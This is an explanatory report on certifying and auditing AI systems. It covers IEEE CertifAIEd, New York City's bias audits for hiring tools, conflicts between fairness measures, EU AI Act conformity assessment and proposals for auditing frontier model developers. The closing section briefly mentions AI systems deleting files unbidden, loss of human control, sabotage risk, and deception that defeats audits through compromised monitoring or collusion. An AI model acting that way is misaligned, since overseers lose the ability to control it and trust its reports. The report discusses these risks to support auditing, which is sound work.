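A certificate can show that an AI system met a particular measure of fairness on a particular set of data, but not that the system is fair by everyone's standards. People mean different things by fairness, and a system that satisfies one meaning may have to violate another.

### From an aim to a check

Suppose Tarnbrook promises that its software for ranking job applications treats women fairly. An auditor can't check this until someone decides which outcome matters (a high rank, an interview or a job), whom to compare the women with (all men, or equally qualified men), which applications to count, and how large a gap to accept. Tarnbrook might require that, among people who applied to its clients last year, the interview rate for women was at least 80% of the rate for men. Two auditors with the same records should then get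 the same answer.

The rule is checkable because it leaves a lot out, including older applicants, disabled applicants and what happened after the interview. A client could satisfy it by interviewing women it had no intention of hiring.

An auditor could instead check Tarnbrook's procedures for dealing with bias, as in a management system audit. The auditor can ask the same questions about a hiring tool and a medical one, but the answers don't show how many women got interviews. The best-known ethics certificate relies mostly on questions about procedures.

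### IEEE CertifAIEd

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also publishes technical standards, certifies the ethics of AI products through its CertifAIEd programme. ADMIN Magazine's *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications* reproduces the programme's four sets of criteria from the announcement.

- *Transparency* concerns the values built into a system's design, and how openly its makers disclose the choices they made.
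- *Accountability* rests on the principle that the people and organisations who design a system remain responsible for what it does.
- *Algorithmic bias* concerns preventing systematic errors and repeated behaviour that lead to unfair outcomes.
- *Privacy* concerns respect for the private life and public identity of individuals, groups and communities.

IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias* (2022), which IEEE labels "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD", sets out the top level of the bias criteria. Volunteer experts developed the criteria over 16 workshops. They identified six factors that help an organisation control bias and one that hinders it, a lack of openness about how the organisation makes decisions. Each factor has requirements and a list of evidence.

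| Aim | Example of a requirement | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A capable and willing organisation | Devote enough resources to bias | An organisation chart showing who is responsible |
| A clear purpose | Define an acceptable level of performance | Test results and audit reports showing that the system reaches it |
| A good fit with the setting | Do not move the system to a new setting without adjusting it | Logs of the adjustments and tests on local data |
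| Justified use of traits such as race or sex | Explain why the system uses them | A written justification, including what would happen without them |
| Monitoring | Plan when to intervene if bias appears | Documented triggers, with reasons for the thresholds |

The fourth row shows why the criteria require judgement. A ban on using data on a person's sex would be easy to audit, but medical software may need that information to recommend the right procedure. A company may also need data on race or sex to detect and correct discrimination that enters through other data.

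The scheme's evidence includes some test results as well as policies. The criteria contain no numerical limit on bias. The company sets the thresholds and the assessor judges its reasons for them, as under the Fraunhofer catalogue.

Assessors score most of the evidence from 1 to 5. A score of 3 means the product "meets baseline requirements" and is usually enough to pass, though IEEE may require a higher score where the risk is high. The number of requirements depends on the product's likely impact, and only a high-impact product must satisfy all of them.

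### How an assessment runs, and who holds the mark

IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification*, a brochure for applicants, describes four stages of certification. First, an authorised assessor and the company agree on what the assessment will cover. They then draw up a profile of which human values the product affects and how strongly, and this profile determines the criteria. An impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 covers some of the same topics. In the third stage, the company collects evidence, gets the assessor's feedback on it, and writes a "Case for Ethics" arguing that the product meets each criterion. Finally, a separate certifier reviews this document and the related material, and decides whether to issue the certificate and the mark.

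The certifier therefore works largely from a case the company wrote and the assessor helped to improve. The certifier's review helps catch weak arguments, but it is less likely to catch a problem the company never looked for, since the brochure doesn't mention any test that the certifier runs on the product. IEEE describes the product certification as an assessment of "ethics governance" during design and implementation.

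The City of Vienna was the first city to earn the mark. IEEE quotes the city's deputy director general, Peter Weinelt, as saying that data security and data protection must come first when using AI. Certified products go into a registry, where a buyer can look for a vendor's name.

Buyers should also check which CertifAIEd credential a vendor has. Individuals can earn a professional certificate, which covers only their own knowledge. A product can carry the "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" logo after a credentialed individual has given it what IEEE calls "a basic review". IEEE warns that these assessments don't meet the requirements for product certification. The company pays $499 a year for the listing and can later upgrade to full certification for $2,999.

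### New York's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, takes a more numerical approach. It requires an audit but not a certificate. An employer may use an automated tool to help screen job candidates or choose employees for promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

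The main result of the audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

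*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or 0.4, and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it may be breaking others.

Many tools give each candidate a score instead of selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this comparison can't reliably detect bias, because it ignores how scores are spread across the rest of the range. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, it interviews 16% of the men and 4% of the women, so the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

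According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also don't specify whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole decision, including the recruiter who reads the ranking. Some auditors check more than the rules require. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes criteria for these audits that also cover the company's governance and risk assessment, on the grounds that mathematics alone doesn't capture how bias affects people.

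### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (2024), the first large check on compliance, found very few audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a keen applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because it applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for example by counting for more than any other criterion. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and outsiders can't see how it reached that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply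 to them.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers may be hiding worse results, since publishing a low ratio could help someone sue them. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer also took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though the researchers couldn't establish why.

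Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough for the audit to be included. The later sample was also larger.

Many of the ratios are uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor left out applicants whose race or sex was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If those 50 were all women and the tool had rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If the tool had selected all 50, the ratio would rise to about 1.27.

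Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely, since it assumes that all the missing applicants belong to one group. When they instead divided the missing applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, 28% of the ratios were below 0.8.

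Employers may also pool their data with that of other companies using the same tool, so readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Where there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data. At least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so its audit couldn't show how the tool treats anyone.

### Enforcement and recent changes

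The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32 audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

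The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised written procedures and staff training, and said it would ask for demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. It has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. In its 17 November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale predicts tougher enforcement and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The city's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

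The federal rules that the city's audits draw on may disappear. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretation of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. According to The National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, but the agency had not issued a final rule when the article appeared. *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, 2026) reports that on 21 July the EEOC also proposed to end the form on which larger private employers report the race and sex of their staff. New York's audits use the categories from that form. Auditors could still calculate impact ratios without either document, but a ratio of 0.75 would carry less weight if the EEOC no longer endorsed the 0.8 threshold.

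### Why fairness measures conflict

Better data and stricter enforcement would make the impact ratio more reliable, but they wouldn't settle whether it is the right measure, and other reasonable measures can give conflicting results.

Suppose Tarnbrook's software selects applicants for interview from two groups, A and B. Four quantities describe how well it does this in each group.

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group's applicants who are suitable for the job.
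- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of selected applicants who are suitable.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of suitable applicants whom the software rejects.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the software selects.

Any three of them determine the fourth:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. The suitable applicants whom the software selects make up p × (1−FNR) of the group. For each of them, the software selects an average of (1−PPV)/PPV unsuitable applicants, so multiplying the two expressions gives the share of the group that is unsuitable but selected. Dividing that by 1−p, the share that is unsuitable, gives the false positive rate.

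Suppose that in both groups, 80% of the people the software selects are suitable (PPV = 0.8), and it rejects 20% of the suitable applicants (FNR = 0.2). The groups differ only in their base rate, which is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable applicants selected | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable applicants | 500 | 800 |
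| Unsuitable applicants selected | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

Tarnbrook can truthfully tell its clients that selected applicants from either group are equally likely to be suitable, and it can tell suitable applicants that they have the same chance of an interview in either group. But an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The impact ratio for group B is 0.4, half the four-fifths threshold.

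Tarnbrook could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% by selecting 160 of its unsuitable applicants instead of 40. Then only half the people selected from group B would be suitable, compared with 80% from group A, and interviewers might start to distrust the software's choices from group B. To reach an impact ratio of 0.8, Tarnbrook would have to select 400 people from group B, which has only 200 suitable applicants.

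The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, or if the software never selects an unsuitable applicant. Few hiring tools are likely to be that accurate. Whether the base rates are equal is harder to judge, because someone has to decide who counts as suitable. If Tarnbrook judges suitability by managers' past ratings of employees, and those managers underrated people from group B, the real base rates may be closer than they appear in the records. The software would then look equally accurate for both groups while repeating the managers' bias.

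A certifier can check all this arithmetic but can't use it to decide whether clients, suitable applicants or the groups as a whole have the best claim to equal treatment. In its bias criteria, IEEE acknowledges that avoiding bias completely is impossible and that designers have to balance ethical requirements, such as equal accuracy against equal false positive rates. Its advice on applying the criteria also offers several measures of bias to choose from. Two hiring tools could therefore carry the same mark even if their makers had made opposite trade-offs. A fairness certificate would be more useful to a buyer if it included the measure, the groups, the data and the result.

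### Do ethics labels mostly improve reputations?

Critics object that ethics labels certify procedures, and that a company can use a label to gain a better reputation than its product deserves. Researchers call this practice "ethics washing" or, for audits, "audit washing".

The marketing of these labels gives the critics some support. The first benefit IEEE lists in its brochure is that certification will help applicants "project an image of responsibility". IEEE also says that its cheaper "assessed with" logo "proves company dedication to ethical AI", although the logo requires only a basic review. A company that mainly wants the image has little reason to do more than earn a score of 3, although none of this shows that a certified product is biased.

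Numerical audits can serve the same purpose. Gerchick and colleagues found that one vendor said its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently didn't report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even though the audits lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

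Defenders reply that without certification, buyers and applicants have almost no information for judging a system. *AI Certification* (2021) presents certification as a way to narrow the gap between what a developer knows about its system and what outsiders can find out. A summary of that paper in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* adds that companies have more reason to meet ethical standards if they can show this to customers who care.

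The reply is strongest when the company publishes its measurements, because outsiders can then challenge them. Gerchick and colleagues needed the figures employers had posted to show that many of New York's audits were weak, and the Comptroller's staff needed them to recheck the city's work. An applicant who learns that a tool's impact ratio is 0.75 can ask the employer to explain it, but an ethics mark alone gives her no result to question. IEEE's four-stage process ends with a mark and a registry entry, and doesn't include publishing the Case for Ethics.

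However, publication gives employers a reason to avoid measuring or to keep bad results to themselves, and New York's law makes this easy by letting them decide whether it applies. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would post them all in one place and keep the old ones. Employers could no longer quietly take down a bad result, but they could still claim that their tools didn't need an audit.

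## What does the law require to be certified?

Few laws require an AI system to have a certificate from an independent body. The main AI law that requires conformity assessment is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Even under the Act, most companies that sell high-risk AI systems will be allowed to assess their own systems, and they don't have to start until December 2027.

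The Act places most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. Tarnbrook is the provider of its software for ranking job applications, and the employers that use it are deployers.

### Which systems are high-risk

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. It bans some, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools (except for medical or safety reasons), and classifies others as high-risk. There are two kinds of high-risk system.

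One kind of high-risk system is defined by a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice. Tarnbrook's ranking software is high-risk because it helps employers choose whom to hire. The refund agent isn't, because customer service is not on the list. Dhiman notes that scholars have criticised this approach because a system's category depends on whether its purpose is listed, not on how likely or serious the harm is. A provider can conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, but it must then document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

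The other kind is AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The AI is high-risk if it is either the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product's own law requires a third-party assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since narrowed the meaning of "safety component". In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would count, but software that only shortens waiting times would not, unless its failure could hurt someone.

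Articles 9 to 15 of the Act require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, write technical documentation, keep logs, inform deployers, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, which is a set of procedures for making sure the provider complies with the Act.

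### The two routes

A provider can show that it meets these requirements in one of two ways. One is internal control, described in Annex VI, which involves no outside party. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider first checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

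The other route, described in Annex VII, uses a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out such assessments. The notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and continues to check the quality management system afterwards. It can ask the provider for more tests and, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, must run suitable tests itself if the provider's are unsatisfactory.

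The European Commission's *Article 43* gives the rules for who takes which route.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, such as hiring and credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems for which those standards don't exist, or whose provider has applied only some of them | A notified body |
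| AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires |

The Act therefore doesn't require Tarnbrook, or a company whose software helps judges research the law, to hire an outside assessor. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs a notified body, a public supervisory authority acts as that body.

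The Omnibus clarifies that a manufacturer doesn't need a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the law governing the product lets manufacturers assess it themselves when they follow harmonised standards, they can still do so, provided they also apply standards, or substitutes written by the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements.

Some systems are high-risk in both ways. A hospital's software for sorting emergency patients may be a medical device, and Annex III also lists emergency triage. Under the Omnibus, the software's provider follows the procedure for medical devices.

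The practical argument for internal control is that a provider knows its system well and outside assessors are scarce. But a provider that overlooks a risk when designing a system is likely to overlook it again when assessing it. If Tarnbrook's engineers didn't consider how the ranking treats people who took years off to raise children, they won't have documented it, and the documentation is what they examine. The Act lets the Commission move other Annex III systems to the notified-body route later, but the Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

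### What the CE mark asserts

A provider whose system passes by either route signs an EU declaration of conformity and must keep it for ten years. It then adds the CE mark, which also appears on products such as toys and kettles. Software can carry the mark in digital form. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number goes beside the mark.

A CE mark on Tarnbrook's software would mean that Tarnbrook itself had concluded that the software meets the Act's requirements. In ISO's terms, this is a declaration, not a certification. It still means more than a badge of Tarnbrook's own design, because the law fixes what Tarnbrook has to assess, national authorities can demand to see its documents, and a false declaration can have legal consequences. But a job applicant can't learn from the mark how often the software ranks qualified people too low, and a mark without a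 number beside it doesn't show that anyone outside Tarnbrook checked the software.

The provider has to repeat the assessment after any "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. If Tarnbrook's supplier replaces the underlying model, Tarnbrook has to decide whether that is a substantial modification, and it has an incentive to decide that it isn't, because it would then avoid repeating the assessment.

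### Harmonised standards

The Act's requirements are too general to test directly. For example, it requires appropriate accuracy but doesn't specify how a provider should measure the accuracy of a hiring tool. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply these details. The European Commission asks Europe's standards organisations to write them. Two of those organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards for the AI Act through a joint committee called JTC 21.

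According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, when such a standard is published, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

Suppose one of these standards set out how to measure the accuracy of ranking software. If Tarnbrook followed it, an authority that doubted the software's accuracy would have to start by presuming that Tarnbrook had complied. The standards are voluntary, so Tarnbrook could use another method, but it would then have to show that its method was good enough. In its request for the standards, the European Commission explains that the presumption extends only to the requirements covered by the standard, or by the part of it that the provider followed.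 Following a standard on accuracy, for example, would not show that Tarnbrook had arranged proper human oversight.

Harmonised standards are a convenience for Tarnbrook, but for the maker of a biometric system they also determine whether it needs an outside assessor. If the standards are late, the Commission can write "common specifications" to serve the same purpose.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't count

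An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create this presumption, because the standard is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act. It would also be a poor candidate to become one. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* points out that the standard focuses on an organisation's practices, while the Act focuses on individual AI systems. A certificate can cover just one department, but Tarnbrook's duties under the Act would apply to its ranking software regardless of which department was certified.

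ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves the criteria for acceptable risk largely to Tarnbrook. CEN and CENELEC instead wrote a separate quality management standard for the Act, EN 18286. In the draft, prEN 18286, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, quality means complying with all the Act's requirements for providers. The draft has clauses on identifying those requirements, monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents, and an annex on consulting people about their fundamental rights.

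Another annex matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified company wouldn't have to start again. Tarnbrook could reuse its records of staff training and internal responsibilities, for instance. It would still need to add whatever else the Act requires and assess the ranking software itself.

### How far the standards have got

Europe's standards organisations are well behind schedule. According to slides published by the Council of the EU, the Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. It made a new request in 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were then due to begin. Companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards even if they had all arrived on time.

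CEN and CENELEC responded with a faster procedure, which their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional and temporary measure. Normally a draft goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. Under the new procedure, a draft that does well in the enquiry can skip the vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next edition. Providers may therefore have to follow a first edition with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

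EN 18286 was the first of the standards to appear, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. It apparently went to a vote, since iTeh Standards records that one closed in June. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced on 19 October that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert lists the standard as in force from 14 October.

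A provider can therefore now follow a harmonised standard for its quality management system. But EN 18286 covers how the provider organises its work, and standards for the AI system itself are taking longer. The draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, only went out for enquiry in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as its publication date. The Commission would then still have to review it. (A system that meets the EU's separate Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement that way.)

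These standards matter because the committees that write them settle questions the legislators left open, such as how to measure accuracy or bias. On 27 November the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about this work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Where are the notified bodies?

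There may not yet be any notified bodies designated under the AI Act. In January 2026 or earlier, the AIQI Consortium said it knew of none, because most member states had not appointed the authorities that would designate them. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, has since argued that designation can't begin until the EU and its member states adopt further legal acts, which might happen in early 2027.

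To relieve the shortage, the Omnibus lets notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. Their independence and competence must have been checked against certain requirements of the AI Act, and they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. They can submit a single application for designation under both the Act and the product's own law where the product's law provides for one.

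Each designation will cover only certain kinds of AI. The Omnibus introduces one set of codes for products, another for biometric systems and a third for the underlying technology. A body competent to assess AI in lifts would therefore not automatically be allowed to assess face recognition.

### Why the EU postponed the duties

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the systems in Annex III and a year later for AI in products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, less than a week before the first deadline.

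| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Machinery is now regulated separately. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and those requirements must also apply by 2 August 2028.

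The EU's official reasons for the postponement were that standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise the system. In the recitals to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council say that starting on time would have raised companies' costs by more than the original date could justify. The law was ready before there was an agreed way to check compliance or enough people to do the checking. This is strong evidence about the state of AI certification, because the EU had every reason to avoid postponing its best-known technology law. It doesn't show that AI systems are impossible to assess, since some of the delay was administrative.

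The Commission had wanted to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. The final text sets fixed dates instead, so companies can plan, but the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. Tarnbrook could then still assess itself, with less guidance. A company selling face recognition would face a bigger problem, because without the standards it would need a notified body and might have to wait a long time for one.

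Team-NB expects similar problems with medical devices. If designation starts in early 2027, member states must designate the notified bodies, and those bodies must then assess the devices, all by August 2028. Team-NB's members would assess the devices and have an interest in how the rules turn out, but the order of the steps is hard to dispute.

Many systems will also be exempt from the duties for some time. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Tarnbrook could sell its ranking software to one private employer in November 2027 and to a hundred more in 2028, all without a CE mark. This gives companies a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor. However, few AI products stay the same for long, so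 those under active development may soon lose the exemption.

A vendor that advertises "EU AI Act certified" in December 2026 therefore almost certainly means something else, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or its own comparison of its practices with the Act.

### A trial with an emotion recognition system

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a January 2026 paper by three researchers in Graz, Austria, shows what a company can do while it waits. The researchers applied Fraunhofer's assessment catalogue to software that recognises emotions in faces. The software came from an art installation that uses a webcam to detect a visitor's emotions and changes the film on the screen in response. The original software was no longer maintained, so they rebuilt it to be able to repair any faults they found.

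The researchers assessed only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness. They had rated both as medium risk, along with some of the others, which they left out for lack of time.

The rebuilt model sorted faces into four emotions (anger, fear, calm and surprise) and was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Further tests showed that it barely distinguished between the emotions, even when its answer was right. It gave its chosen emotion a probability of only about 27% on average. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, was 1.38. The maximum for four answers is ln 4, or about 1.386, which a model reaches by giving each answer exactly 25%.

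The researchers also couldn't assess fairness at first, because the images came with no information about the people in them. They used software to estimate each person's race, sex and age, and found that most of the faces were white and that middle-aged people were overrepresented. They then added more images and trained a larger model.

| Measure | First model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
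| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (lower is more decisive) | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The improved model passed the reliability assessment, which required at least 60% accuracy. The two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers changed the images as well as the model. The model's confidence also rose, but if the averages cover the same images, its confidence is about 79% and its accuracy only 68%, so it is overconfident. A high confidence score alone doesn't show that a model is reliable, because a reliable model's confidence should match its accuracy.

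To assess fairness, the researchers compared the model's accuracy between groups. The model was right for 69.8% of women and 66.2% of men. Its accuracy was nearly 70% for white people, 67% for Asian people and 62% for African-American people, and the researchers judged these gaps acceptable. Accuracy was only 45.6% for people aged 70 and over, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The researchers couldn't find more images of older faces and pointed out that older people were not the installation's main audience. They recorded the weakness as a known limitation and concluded that the system satisfied the catalogue's fairness criteria.

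The researchers concluded that the catalogue was a valuable guide to development, and that testing can reveal faults that don't show up in documents. The first conclusion seems well supported, since the catalogue's questions led them to collect data they had lacked and to fix a model whose results had been close to random guessing. But this was one small system, and the people who built it also decided how large a gap was acceptable.

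They also said that passing didn't amount to compliance with the AI Act. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and no such standard had been cited when they wrote. The Act places emotion recognition under biometrics, so without harmonised standards the system would have needed assessment by a notified body once the duties applied. An outside assessor might well have accepted the poor results for people over 70 in an art installation, but would have been freer to reject them than the researchers who had trained the model.

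## Who audits the developers of the most capable models?

A few outside organisations examine frontier models, and sometimes their developers, on terms each developer has agreed to, but nobody certifies that a frontier model is safe. These examinations matter to Tarnbrook's customers because Tarnbrook rents its model from one of these developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an audit of a company like Tarnbrook can be fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it builds on.

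Anthropic and OpenAI hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but these cover how a company manages its AI work. To certify the model itself, a certifier would need requirements that a model can fail, and standards for risks such as helping someone build a weapon are only beginning to appear. The product would also have to stay the same for a while, but developers keep changing the filters, tools and instructions around their models, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Much of the evidence is also secret, often for good reason, since a full description of a model's safeguards would help people get around them.

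An audit report suits these conditions better than a certificate because the auditor can describe what she examined, when she examined it, and how much she took on trust, without having to declare that the model passed.

### Testing by permission

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access to frontier models as ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few had early or privileged access, under confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely saw. The developer could influence when the test took place, what it covered and what the evaluators published. Most tests measured what a model could do on one occasion, and companies often updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back.

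These tests have still been useful. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the testing centre at NIST, found safety problems in models before release, and the developers fixed them. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's systems.

But all of this depends on the developer's consent. The UK institute is a government body with specialist staff, but it has no legal power to insist on testing a model, and in 2026 it reportedly had no part in the pre-release testing of one new model. Published results come only from tests that developers allowed, so a buyer may find no bad result for a model because nobody had the chance to look for one.

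### What an audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed proposal for a better system. Some of its more than 40 authors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, and would probably gain from more auditing. The paper proposes that auditors check a developer's claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards, using information the public can't see. The audits would cover four categories of risk.

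- *Intentional misuse.* Someone uses the model to commit fraud, attack a computer network or develop a weapon.
- *Unintended behaviour.* The system does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting important files. This category includes a loss of human control over the system.
- *Information security.* Someone steals the model or its users' data, or tampers with the model.
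- *Emergent social phenomena.* People come to harm through their relationship with the system, for example by becoming emotionally dependent on it.

The researchers compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database and found that it covered every case except those that didn't cause very significant harm or didn't involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars. This is decent evidence that the list fits the harms seen so far, though a record of past incidents can't include kinds of harm that haven't happened yet. The list also deliberately leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

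Most importantly, the proposal calls for auditing the whole company. Suppose Tarnbrook's supplier sells a model with strong safeguards, while the supplier's own engineers use a more capable version without them. An auditor who examined only the public model could truthfully report that the safeguards work. Readers might then conclude that the company has its risks under control, which the auditor hasn't established. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of inference, from a part to the whole, an abstraction error.

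The supplier could mislead readers in the same way unintentionally. It might give the model a new tool after the audit, or combine individually safe components into an unsafe agent. It might also protect its public product well but keep the model's weights on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied the weights could then run the model without the filters the auditor tested.

Auditors would therefore also examine the company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The hardware matters because training a large model takes a lot of computing power, which is hard to hide from someone who can see all the records. Suppose the company has 20,000 chips available for 90 days, or 1.8 million chip-days. If the projects it has disclosed account for only 1.5 million, the other 300,000 might be idle time or an undisclosed model. Interviews and records of decisions could help the auditor find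 out which.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who tests a model for three weeks can be less sure of her findings than one who spends three years inside the company. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that difference clear. The levels measure confidence in the audit's conclusions, not the company's safety, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

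| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, plus a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internal workings of key systems, samples of logs, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
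| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights, and any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or collusion | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
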